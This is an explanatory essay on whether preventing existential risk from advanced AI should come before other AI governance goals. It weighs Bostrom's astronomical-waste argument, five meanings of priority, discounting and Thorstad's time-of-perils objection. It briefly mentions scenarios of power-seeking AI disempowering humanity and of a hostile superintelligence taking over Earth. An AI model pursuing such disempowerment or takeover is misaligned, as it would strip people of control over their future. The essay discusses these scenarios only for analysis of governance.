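# Should preventing existential risk from advanced AI come before other governance goals?

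## What existential risk is and what giving it priority can mean

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI systems. One of the many things people want from it is protection against existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Some philosophers, computer scientists and heads of AI companies think that AI systems more capable than people could cause such an outcome, and some of them think preventing it should come before every other goal of AI governance. Others consider prevention one serious goal among several, or object that it draws effort away from harms AI already causes. People in this debate often misunderstand each other because "existential" covers more than most newcomers expect and "priority" has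 at least five meanings.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present sense in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by whether they were personal, local or global, and by whether people could recover from or cope with the harm (endurable) or not (terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. He called a risk existential if it was both global and terminal, which covered anything that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) specified that the extinction must be premature and that the potential must be for desirable development.

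An event can meet this definition without anyone dying. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people born afterwards live badly. Bostrom had already imagined that AI might produce such a regime if a small group controlled the first superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human minds in nearly every field, and chose its goals, so that the world from then on reflected the group's values. Greaves also lists a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors fall back to subsistence and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Of the four classes of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's 2013 paper, only one requires extinction. In the other three, humanity never reaches the level of technology it could have reached, reaches it in a way that wastes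 nearly all of its promise, or reaches it successfully but later ruins its prospects.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more gradual route to existential catastrophe. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems take over that work, the need goes away. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little reason to keep its citizens represented. In the milder version of the scenario, people remain well off through shares or public payments but steadily lose influence over what the economy produces and for whom. Kulveit and colleagues consider even this an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer use resources for ends it chose. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials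 until necessities become unaffordable, and extinction could follow.

People disagree about whether losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe if humans still lived comfortably. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith treats it as a separate premise that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and he concedes that this premise can be questioned. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. Someone who expects AI systems to run the world kindly and well could accept every factual part of the scenario but deny that it would lower this value much. Bostrom grants that the concept is partly evaluative, so two people can agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether it is an existential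 catastrophe.

Not every extinction qualifies, either. Physics will eventually make humanity's survival impossible, and Greaves points out that an extinction that came only then would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions. Bostrom counts such an end as a success if humanity has by then realised a good part of its potential. Nor does either philosopher consider it a disaster if *Homo sapiens* disappears because its descendants became another species, through evolution or their own technology, provided that they live well and keep the intelligence and sentience that make human lives matter. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's remark that he does not mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. "Human extinction" in the definition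 therefore means a premature end that leaves no such successors.

Whether premature extinction would be very bad depends on one's ethics. Greaves notes that a theory that puts relieving suffering far above creating happiness may not condemn it, and neither may someone who thinks mostly of the harm humans do to other animals. People with these views would probably still consider a permanent worldwide tyranny a catastrophe.

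### Disasters from which humanity could recover

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. If the same Reich were permanent and worldwide, it would be an existential catastrophe. The cruelty would be the same and the death toll might be too, but humanity could never recover.

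The category has no clear boundary at either end. At the lower end, *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research on extinction, finds no single precise definition of a global catastrophic risk, so an estimate of the chance of "catastrophe" means little unless one knows how much harm its author had in mind. At the upper end, the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the question of how much of humanity's potential must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. Permanence is also hard to judge, since nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover could be sure that it would last. Greaves sees this as one reason to define an existential catastrophe by how much an event lowers what one can reasonably expect of the future, rather than by how things eventually turn out.

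The distinction also determines what evidence a claim needs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat a disaster on the scale of civilisation as non-existential if people survive, if enough capacity for civilisation remains or can return, and if people keep or can regain real control over their affairs. To argue that AI could cause extinction, one must explain why intervention would fail, why no population would survive in some remote place, and why survivors could not adapt. To argue that it could cause permanent disempowerment, one must show that people would lose every realistic way of taking back the decisions they hand to AI systems. Evidence that AI could help to kill a hundred million people would establish a catastrophic risk, but would not be enough to support an argument for priority that rests on permanence.

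*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of a critical book on this literature, complains that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so put historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser class. Bostrom had written that an endurable risk, one humanity could recover from, is not necessarily acceptable or minor. That answers the complaint about the definition, but it doesn't justify ranking disasters by the label alone, because whether humanity could recover from a disaster doesn't by itself show whether preventing it deserves funding.

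The other goals of AI governance are more familiar. Governments and the public want AI systems to treat job and loan applicants fairly, respect privacy, and not help fraudsters. They want to protect workers and also gain from economic growth. They want voters, courts and parliaments to keep control over the companies that build AI. Another goal is to prevent catastrophes from which humanity could recover, although much of that work also reduces existential risk.

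### From a definition to a claim of priority

The strong claim of priority came soon after the definition. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts that Bostrom argued in the essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for anyone who judges outcomes by the total well-being of everyone who ever lives and is neutral about risk. Ten years later Bostrom made the broader claim that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone who acts from impersonal concern for humankind. He offered such people a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Both claims are about what follows from a moral outlook, so they don't settle how a parliament should divide a budget when voters hold many different outlooks.

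The subject reached the newspapers in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", including pandemics and nuclear war. Its many signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

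The sentence places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, although people often cite it as if it put that risk above everything else. A signatory could think all three equally important. The sentence doesn't mention fairness, privacy or jobs, so it doesn't rank extinction against them. It also leaves out the permanent tyrannies and powerless survivors that the wider definition covers. In the press release, the Center for AI Safety added that the harms people already feel must also be addressed, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a preamble about "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". The best-known public document on the subject therefore supports treating extinction from AI as one priority among others, and it would be a stretch to read into it the stronger priority that the 2003 essay had claimed.

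### Five meanings of priority

Lexical priority is the strictest kind of priority. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* defines one moral requirement as lexically prior to another if people must uphold the first however many times they have to violate the second. The term, which Smith credits to John Rawls, refers to dictionary order, where later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same. A standard example is that no number of mild headaches outweighs one innocent life. In AI governance, lexical priority would mean choosing any gain in existential safety, however small, over any gain in privacy, jobs or fairness, however large.

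Priority can instead mean measuring all the goals on one scale and giving existential safety more weight than the others. A large enough gain on another goal can still outweigh a gain in existential safety, and the debate is about how large the weight should be. Weights of two and a million both count as priority in this sense, but they lead to very different budgets.

A risk ceiling is a maximum acceptable level of risk, say one chance in a thousand over the coming century. Reducing the risk comes before other goals until it falls below the ceiling, after which existential safety is weighed against them like any other goal. People who want AI to be "safe enough" probably have something like this in mind.

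To give a goal marginal priority is to claim that the next unit of money or effort would do the most good if it went to that goal. This does not show how much the goal matters in total. A town that already has clean water may be right to spend its next million on the library, even though water matters more than books. The claim can be true while few people work on a problem and stop being true once many do. Bostrom's advice to philanthropists is partly of this kind. He argues that because altruism is scarce, donors should send it where it achieves the most.

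A goal may also come first only in time, because the chance to act on it will soon be gone. Timing can also be a reason to leave existential risk until later, and either argument is only as good as the forecast behind it. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, advises policymakers to deal with more urgent harms before existential risk, because generally intelligent machines still seemed remote. It accepts that someone must eventually address existential risk. But its timetable rested on the judgement that the AI agents of July 2025 were nowhere near able to do the work of an ordinary technician in AI research, and that judgement now looks wrong.

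The right reading of priority may depend on who is asking. A charity with a small budget can ignore most of the world's problems, so marginal priority is nearly all it has to consider. A government has duties to people with different values and must keep up many functions at once, such as running the courts, so a weight or a ceiling suits it better than an exclusive claim. A company that develops advanced AI creates part of the risk itself and imposes it on people who never agreed to it. Its natural question is how much risk it may impose at all, which is a question about a ceiling. That question could arise even if the company gave nothing to charity and had no view about the long-term future.

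### Two policies at the same cost

These readings can lead to different choices. Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A cuts the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, for instance from 1% to 0.999%. Policy B saves 100,000 lives for certain.

Comparing them requires expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive, and 8 billion times 1/100,000 is 80,000, so policy A saves 80,000 expected lives. This figure is an average and doesn't describe any possible outcome, because policy A either saves everybody, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, or makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

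If we count only present lives, policy B is better, by 100,000 to 80,000. Under lexical priority, the government should choose policy A regardless of the 100,000 certain deaths. Under a weighted sum, it should choose policy A if a life saved from extinction counts for more than 1.25 lives saved in other ways, which is not a large weight. Such a life might count for more because extinction would also end every family, language and unfinished piece of work. Including people who have yet to be born would change the sum far more than this weight would.

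Under a risk ceiling, which policy comes first depends on the current level of risk. If the ceiling is 0.1% and the risk of extinction is 1%, policy A comes first. If the risk is already down to 0.05%, the ceiling no longer affects the choice, and policy B comes first because it saves more expected lives. While the risk is above the ceiling, though, the rule is as strict as lexical priority. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% would take 900 rounds of policy A, which together would save 72 million expected lives. The same money spent on policy B would save 90 million. Anyone who proposes a ceiling has to explain why reaching it is worth saving 18 million fewer expected lives, or else allow an exception when the loss grows too large.

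Marginal priority depends on what others have already done. Suppose nobody has yet tried the easy measures against extinction, and the first round of spending reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 50,000. That saves 160,000 lives in expectation, which is more than policy B saves even on the plain count. The second round reduces the probability by only 1 in 100,000, so policy B is then the better choice, although the value of a life is the same in both rounds.

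Suppose policy A works only before companies release a certain kind of AI system, while policy B will be available next year on the same terms. A government that can afford one policy a year should then take A now and B next year, provided that waiting doesn't reduce the number of lives B would save by more than 80,000 and that next year's money has no better use. This holds even if the government believes B is the better policy, because taking both would save an expected 180,000 lives.

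### The trouble with strict lexical priority

If policy A cut the risk of extinction by only one in a trillion, it would save 0.008 expected lives. Under lexical priority it would still beat policy B, even if B saved a billion people, a ranking hardly anyone will accept.

The difficulty also arises in ordinary choices. Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, observes that on anyone's evidence, almost any action has at least a slight chance of fitting almost any interesting description. Almost any law could slightly raise or lower the probability of extinction. A law that improves schools, for example, might help train an engineer who later prevents a disaster. A minister who gave lexical priority to preventing extinction would hardly ever find two options tied on that risk, so privacy and jobs would hardly ever count for their own sake. Huemer's own example is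 a donor who thinks that great art outranks any amount of poverty relief. Since nearly anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, the donor would have to keep spending all the money on training artists forever.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* replies to Huemer that a lexical ranking need not confine people to a narrow range of actions. The reply is fair up to a point, since a society with honest courts and an educated public presumably handles dangerous technology better, so someone who cared only about survival would still fund both. But the courts would then matter only as a means to survival, and when the two goals conflict, as they do in the choice between the shrunken policy A and policy B, the ranking's result would be as hard to accept as before.

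Huemer considers applying the lexical rule only when the outcome is certain, and finds that it would then never apply, because no policy is certain to prevent extinction. The remaining option is to apply it only when the probability at stake reaches some threshold. But a government could then turn down many small reductions in risk that together are large. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Policy A cuts the risk by only 1 in 100,000, so a government offered it a thousand times could turn it down each time, and would have passed up a total cut of one percentage point.

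A risk ceiling has the same problem if it applies to one decision at a time. Ten companies might each release a system that adds 0.02% to the risk of extinction, well under a ceiling of 0.1%, but together they would add about 0.2%. A ceiling on the total avoids this, but then whether one company may go ahead depends on what the other nine have done, so somebody has to track the total and divide the allowance among them.

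Philosophers have tried to repair the lexical view. Its crudest form gives the worst outcome infinite disvalue. Smith illustrates the problem with a doctor choosing among three drugs, which have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing the patient. Any positive chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so all three drugs come out equally bad and the doctor has no reason to pick the safest. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can still give satisfactory guidance. As Smith explains it, the repair keeps different kinds of value on separate scales and permits people to ignore risks that are small enough. Smith adds that whether a risk can be ignored should depend on how abnormal the outcome would be, not how improbable, and explicitly declines to argue that anything really has lexical priority.

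This work answers the charge that lexical priority is incoherent. It is less help to a government choosing between the two policies, which would have to decide whether a cut of 1 in 100,000 is negligible. If it is, policy B wins even if it saves only one person. If it isn't, policy A wins however many lives policy B would save. A small change in what counts as negligible can therefore move the verdict from one extreme to the other, while most people's judgement about such trades is more gradual.

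Bostrom does not defend the strict view either. He calls maxipok "not a principle of absolute validity" because there are other moral ends. But a weighted sum can come very close to the strict view. With a weight of a million, policy A would beat a policy B that saved 40 billion people, five times the number alive today. Rejecting lexical priority but accepting a weight that large changes very little in practice. The usual reason for accepting such a large weight is the number of people who might live in the future if humanity survives.

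## The argument from the size of the future

If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Bostrom argues that their number makes reducing existential risk more important than almost anything else an altruist could do. In the example above, policy A cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and so saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, while policy B saves 100,000 lives for certain. If we also count future people, policy A saves 100 billion lives in expectation, even on his most cautious estimate of their number.

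### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. Our galaxy belongs to a group of galaxies, the Virgo Supercluster, with roughly 10^13 stars. If people could eventually settle it, and each star could support 10 billion of them, every second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion lives. He concluded that safety still matters far more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could bring settlement forward by decades at most. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

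The 2013 paper includes an estimate that involves no space travel. Bostrom supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10^16 lives, or ten million billion. A cut in risk of 1 in 100,000 is then worth 10^11 expected lives, a million times as many as policy B saves. Policy A would match policy B if it cut the risk by only 1 in 100 billion. With space settlement, the estimate rises to at least 10^34 years of human life, or to 10^52 lives of ordinary length if future minds run on computers.

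The argument has five premises:

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the future could contain vastly many good lives.
2. It would be a loss if those lives never came about.
3. Value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, whenever people live them.
4. People today can change the probability of existential catastrophe.
5. The best choice is the one with the highest expected value.

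If all five are true, reducing the probability of existential catastrophe is worth more than almost any other good, because even a tiny reduction applies to an enormous number of lives.

Maxipok is a working rule based on this conclusion. It favors the option most likely to lead to an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it has to estimate only that likelihood, not how good each possible future would be, so the rule ignores differences in value among OK outcomes, which may be large. Maxipok also differs from choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Bostrom points out that since nobody can rule out extinction, a person who always chose that way would have to assume that the end was near and enjoy the time left.

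The premise about the size of the future is fairly easy to defend. The estimate assumes a population of a billion, an eighth of today's, so it would hold even if birth rates fell steeply. It also assumes that the lives would be good, but Bostrom considers this an undemanding assumption, since people commonly think that even present lives are worth living. The difficulty is that 10^16 is the number of lives there could be if humanity lasts the full billion years, and it may well not last that long.

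### People who never exist

Bostrom quotes a passage in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that the few thousand years of civilisation so far may be a tiny fraction of its whole history.

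Many people deny that losing this history would be a loss of the relevant kind. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A couple who decide not to have a child wrong no one. On this view the same is true of a generation that lets humanity end, apart from the harm to people already alive. Bostrom accepts that this makes his argument weaker. In 2003 he estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss on the same broad scale as those from world poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view should regard existential risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern". On that view policy A is still worth 80,000 lives, but policy B is better.

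He also replies that if medicine learned to halt ageing, some people alive today might survive to share in the enormous future. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, and a 1% chance of a billion years of life is worth far more, in expectation, than 40 years. This depends, however, on the last million years of such a life being about as valuable as the first. It also gives people a reason to hurry, since anyone who dies of old age before the technology arrives would miss that future, so a person who wanted AI companies to move faster could accept the whole argument. Bostrom acknowledges that someone with this view must weigh deaths from old age against deaths from extinction, while someone who counts all possible lives equally should always choose safety over speed.

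A stronger reply is that person-affecting views have consequences few people would accept. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so what governments do now affects which people will be alive in 2200. Suppose a policy leaves the people of 2200 with a poisoned planet but lives that are still just worth living. The policy isn't worse for any of them, because without it they would never have existed, so on a person-affecting view the harm to their planet doesn't count against it. Anyone who thinks we owe our distant descendants a decent climate has to reject that conclusion.

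But rejecting it doesn't commit anyone to the premise that it is a loss if future people never exist. Someone can believe that whoever lives in 2200 should live well without thinking it matters much whether anybody is alive then, or whether there are ten billion people rather than one billion.

There are other reasons to want humanity to continue. Bostrom cites Robert Adams, who thinks people owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, and suggests that we may also have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Such reasons can make extinction much worse than 8 billion separate deaths, but they don't support a figure like 10^11 because they don't involve adding up future lives. Bostrom grants that the priority of preventing existential risk varies between moral theories, and notes that James Lenman thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity ends, as long as it isn't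 too soon.

Someone who doubts that absent lives are a loss might still weight the idea by its chance of being right. If that chance is 1%, policy A is worth 1% of 10^11 lives, or a billion, which is 10,000 times as many as policy B saves. This calculation assumes that we can compare value across moral theories, and it favours whichever theory involves the largest numbers, however unlikely that theory is. As Bostrom says, how to act under moral uncertainty is an open question.

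### Discounting the future

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes, partly because it may never come and partly because of pure time preference, the view that a later benefit matters less simply because it is later.

Even a low rate of pure time preference removes most of the value of future lives from the calculation. Bostrom's 10^16 lives over a billion years amount to 10 million new lives a year. At a discount rate of 1% a year, they count for as much as 1 billion lives today. Adding the 8 billion people already alive makes policy A worth 90,000 lives, so policy B is once again better. Bostrom's claim that some discounting would leave his conclusion unchanged holds for the earthbound estimate only at very low rates, or at rates that fall over time. At 0.1% a year, future lives count for as much as 10 billion lives today, which makes policy A worth 180,000 lives,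 less than twice as many as policy B saves.

The reply is that pure time preference is hard to justify. At 1% a year, one death today outweighs a million deaths 1,400 years from now. David Thorstad (2023) reports in *High risk, low reward* that many philosophers find it hard to see how the mere date of a benefit could make it matter less. A government may have good reasons to discount money, which it can invest, but it doesn't follow that it should discount lives at the same rate.

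### Tiny probabilities of huge value

Expected value gives strange results when the numbers are extreme. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that the estimate of 10^52 lives had only a 1% chance of being correct, and that some action would cut existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He concluded that the action would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives. (His inputs imply an even larger multiple.) No one could ever detect such a small reduction. But if someone made a barely credible case that it was real, a minister who chose by expected value alone would have to close every hospital in the country to pay for it. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of huge value govern every choice. The result is much like lexical priority, although nobody has assumed a lexical ranking.

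One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but as described earlier, many negligible cuts in risk can add up to a large one. Another is to put a ceiling on how much value an outcome can have. That means giving up the premise that value adds up, and in a civilisation already near the ceiling, the deaths of a billion people would hardly count. Bostrom doesn't claim to have a solution, and in a note he lists extremely small chances among the unresolved problems for theories that add up value.

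The charge of fanaticism is much weaker against policy A. A probability of 1 in 100,000 is small, but people fasten their seat belts against smaller chances of dying on any single trip. Many who would put existential risk first also think the danger is large. Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and if that is roughly right, a serious international effort might cut the risk by whole percentage points. Fanaticism is a problem for the argument from 10^52 lives and for donors whose own effect is minute, but it doesn't show that a government should ignore policy A.

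A government needs to know which way its policy would move the risk. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 1 in 500,000. On the estimate of 10^16 future lives, the measure is still worth 20 billion lives, but at even odds it would be worth nothing. A technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards Earth, and according to Thorstad, Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea for that reason. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to prevent existential catastrophe, such as an expansion of oppressive security agencies, could easily increase the total risk.

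### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2022) makes the most probing criticism in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. He accepts all the moral premises for the sake of argument, including that future lives count fully and that expected value is the right guide. He then asks how long the future will be if the risk is as high as people who worry about it believe.

He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of this series:

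v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a policy removes all of this century's risk but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity gets this century for certain and then faces the same prospects as before, worth 4v, so the total rises from 4v to 5v. At 0.1%, it rises from 999v to 1,000v. The gain is v whatever the level of risk.

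This is far from Bostrom's result because the two calculations rest on different assumptions about later risks. Multiplying a reduction in risk by 10^16 lives assumes that surviving now secures the full billion years. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that such estimates are inflated by errors such as confusing the risk over the whole future with the risk in one period, and ignoring the background risk that remains.

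The result changes if the danger passes. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. The future is then worth 80% of 1,000v, or 800v. Removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000v, a gain of 200v from the same act.

The table applies these assumptions to policy A. Every row except the last uses today's population of 8 billion and a lifespan of a century, so v is 8 billion lives. Policy B saves 100,000 lives in every row.

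| Assumption about the future | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one (including this one) | Expected lives policy A saves |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 1 | 80,000 |
| The risk is 20% in every century | 5 | 400,000 |
| The risk is 1% in every century | 100 | 8 million |
| After this century the risk is 0.1% per century | 1,000 | 80 million |
| Bostrom's billion years, with a billion people at a time | 10 million | 100 billion |

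Policy A still beats policy B whenever future people count. But if the risk stays at 20%, policy A is better by a factor of four instead of a million. A somewhat more effective version of policy B, or a modest extra weight on saving people for certain, could reverse the ranking. The table also shows that the more pessimistic someone is about the risk in later centuries, the less a given cut in this century's risk is worth. Many people assume instead that a high estimate of existential risk strengthens the case for giving it priority.

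A defender might answer that later centuries will be worth more than this one. Thorstad calculates how such growth would affect the value of a policy that removes a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a baseline risk of 20% per century. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the policy adds 0.5v. It adds 4.5v if value grows with the square of that number, and 60.5v if value grows with the cube.

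Some readers thought even this growth was too slow. In a forum discussion of the 2022 paper *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, one commenter argued that humanity uses so little of the sun's energy that later centuries might be more than a billion times as valuable as this one. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has about a one in three chance of surviving five centuries. If value grew a billionfold by then, policy A would again be worth an astronomical amount, even if the risk never fell. Thorstad urges caution about assuming rapid growth, because demographic models project a shrinking population and continuous expansion into space would take an unusually determined civilisation. The objection therefore depends on forecasts of both growth and risk.

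### Whether the dangerous period will end

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Thorstad argues that someone who thinks the risk is high now must also believe in such a period, and a short one, to support the claim that reducing the risk is overwhelmingly important. A person with a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend, and a long life afterwards if they survive, would spend almost anything on staying alive until Monday. If the daily risk lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time they had. Suppose again that a policy removes a tenth of this century's risk, and that the risk is 20% a century until it drops to 0.1%. The policy gains 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts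 fifty.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this hope too vague to support a drop in risk of a hundredfold or more. He uses unity as an example. Countries may neglect existential risk because each cares mainly about its own citizens, but China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. Even for a country with 5% of the world's population, the factor would be only twenty.

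Thorstad thinks the best argument that existential risk will eventually fall comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. As societies grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk can rise for a time before falling towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear new technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. The model also depends on societies dividing their resources in the best way, but each country has an incentive to let others pay for safety from extinction because everyone benefits from it.

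Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth would probably also reach a colony on Mars. Bostrom is more hopeful about the long run, arguing that once a civilisation has many self-sustaining colonies and has discovered most possible technologies, fewer dangerous surprises remain and no single disaster can reach everyone. He may well be right, but reaching that point could take thousands of years, and the gains in the weekend example depend on the danger ending within a few centuries.

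Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so existential risk was almost certainly low for most of that time. One commenter in the forum discussion asked why, if the risk is high now, it should be more surprising for it to fall again than to stay high forever. Another replied that risk might just as well keep rising with technology, or go up and down. None of these patterns seems improbable enough to dismiss without looking at the technologies themselves.

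### Advanced AI as an end to the danger

The argument that matters most for AI governance is that advanced AI might end the time of perils by placing civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other existential risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote, saying that the questions it raises are too difficult to address in one paper.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post replying to him, describes superintelligent AI as mostly a "transition risk", which humanity faces once, when it builds such systems. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, lasts as long as the weapons exist. If people get through the transition to superintelligence, much of the danger may be over, and if superintelligence is impossible, the danger was never there. A benign system with a permanent advantage over its rivals might also suppress other risks. The post puts the chance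 that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement.

If there is a 5% chance that surviving this century leads to the full 10^16 lives, policy A saves 5 billion expected lives, 50,000 times as many as policy B. Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in his working paper, but a probably false hypothesis can still have a 5% chance of being true. On these figures, the chance would have to fall to around one in a million before policy A saved no more expected future lives than policy B saves now. The objection therefore doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument, but it does show that the argument needs a forecast about the centuries after this one, and no one has a reliable method for making it.

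Safe AI may not bring lasting safety. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is that superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies much easier to create. An AI system that faithfully did what its users asked would not remove this danger, and might increase it if some users wanted weapons.

Permanently preventing such misuse might require watching nearly everyone. Bostrom warns that surveillance on that scale could, without adequate safeguards, produce a permanent totalitarian regime, which is an existential catastrophe by his definition. Anyone who expects AI to end the time of perils therefore has to explain who would control the system that ended it and how people could correct that system if it went wrong.

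## Whether survival is all that matters for the long-term future

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought in January 2026, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi accept Bostrom's claims about the size of the future but reject maxipok. MacAskill is a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement. He and Assadi agree that today's most important decisions matter mainly for their effects on the far future. But they think people alive now may also be able to make a surviving civilisation better, and that this could matter as much as helping it to survive.

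### Making the future likelier or better

Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the future is worth P times K. Now compare some act, x, with a baseline, b, in which one wastes the money or time. MacAskill and Assadi split the gain from the act into two parts:

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

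The part before the plus sign is the act's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the act's trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Someone who follows maxipok looks only at the existential impact.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. The chance of this happening within the century is 1%, and a strong world government would reduce it to zero. But the government would also make authoritarian control permanent and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% worse at every later time. If the future without the government is worth 1, the calculation is:

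(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though that lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%, since the future without it would then be worth less than 0.95. Other dangers don't change the ranking as long as the government has no effect on them. If humanity has only an 80% chance of surviving everything else, the expected values fall to 0.792 without the government and 0.76 with it.

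The result depends on the harm being permanent. If the government fell after a thousand years and humanity went on for a billion, the harm would be 5% of a millionth of the future, and removing a 1% risk of extinction would matter far more. The 5% figure is also invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. So the example shows that following maxipok can lead to bad decisions, but not how often.

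Defenders of maxipok have to explain why trajectory impact is nearly always small. MacAskill and Assadi think the best explanation is a premise they call Dichotomy. Under this premise, almost all possible futures are either near-worthless or near-best, and nothing we do can produce one in between. The only way to improve the long-term future would then be to make a near-best one more likely. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, rather than varying continuously.

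### Why futures might be all or nothing

One reason to believe Dichotomy is that good societies might keep improving until they are close to the best possible. Bostrom mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would do this over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this process to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve 90%.

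They doubt that every surviving society would do so. An immortal dictator might find out what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. They also don't think cultural evolution would make all societies alike, because people who understood its pressures could work together to resist them.

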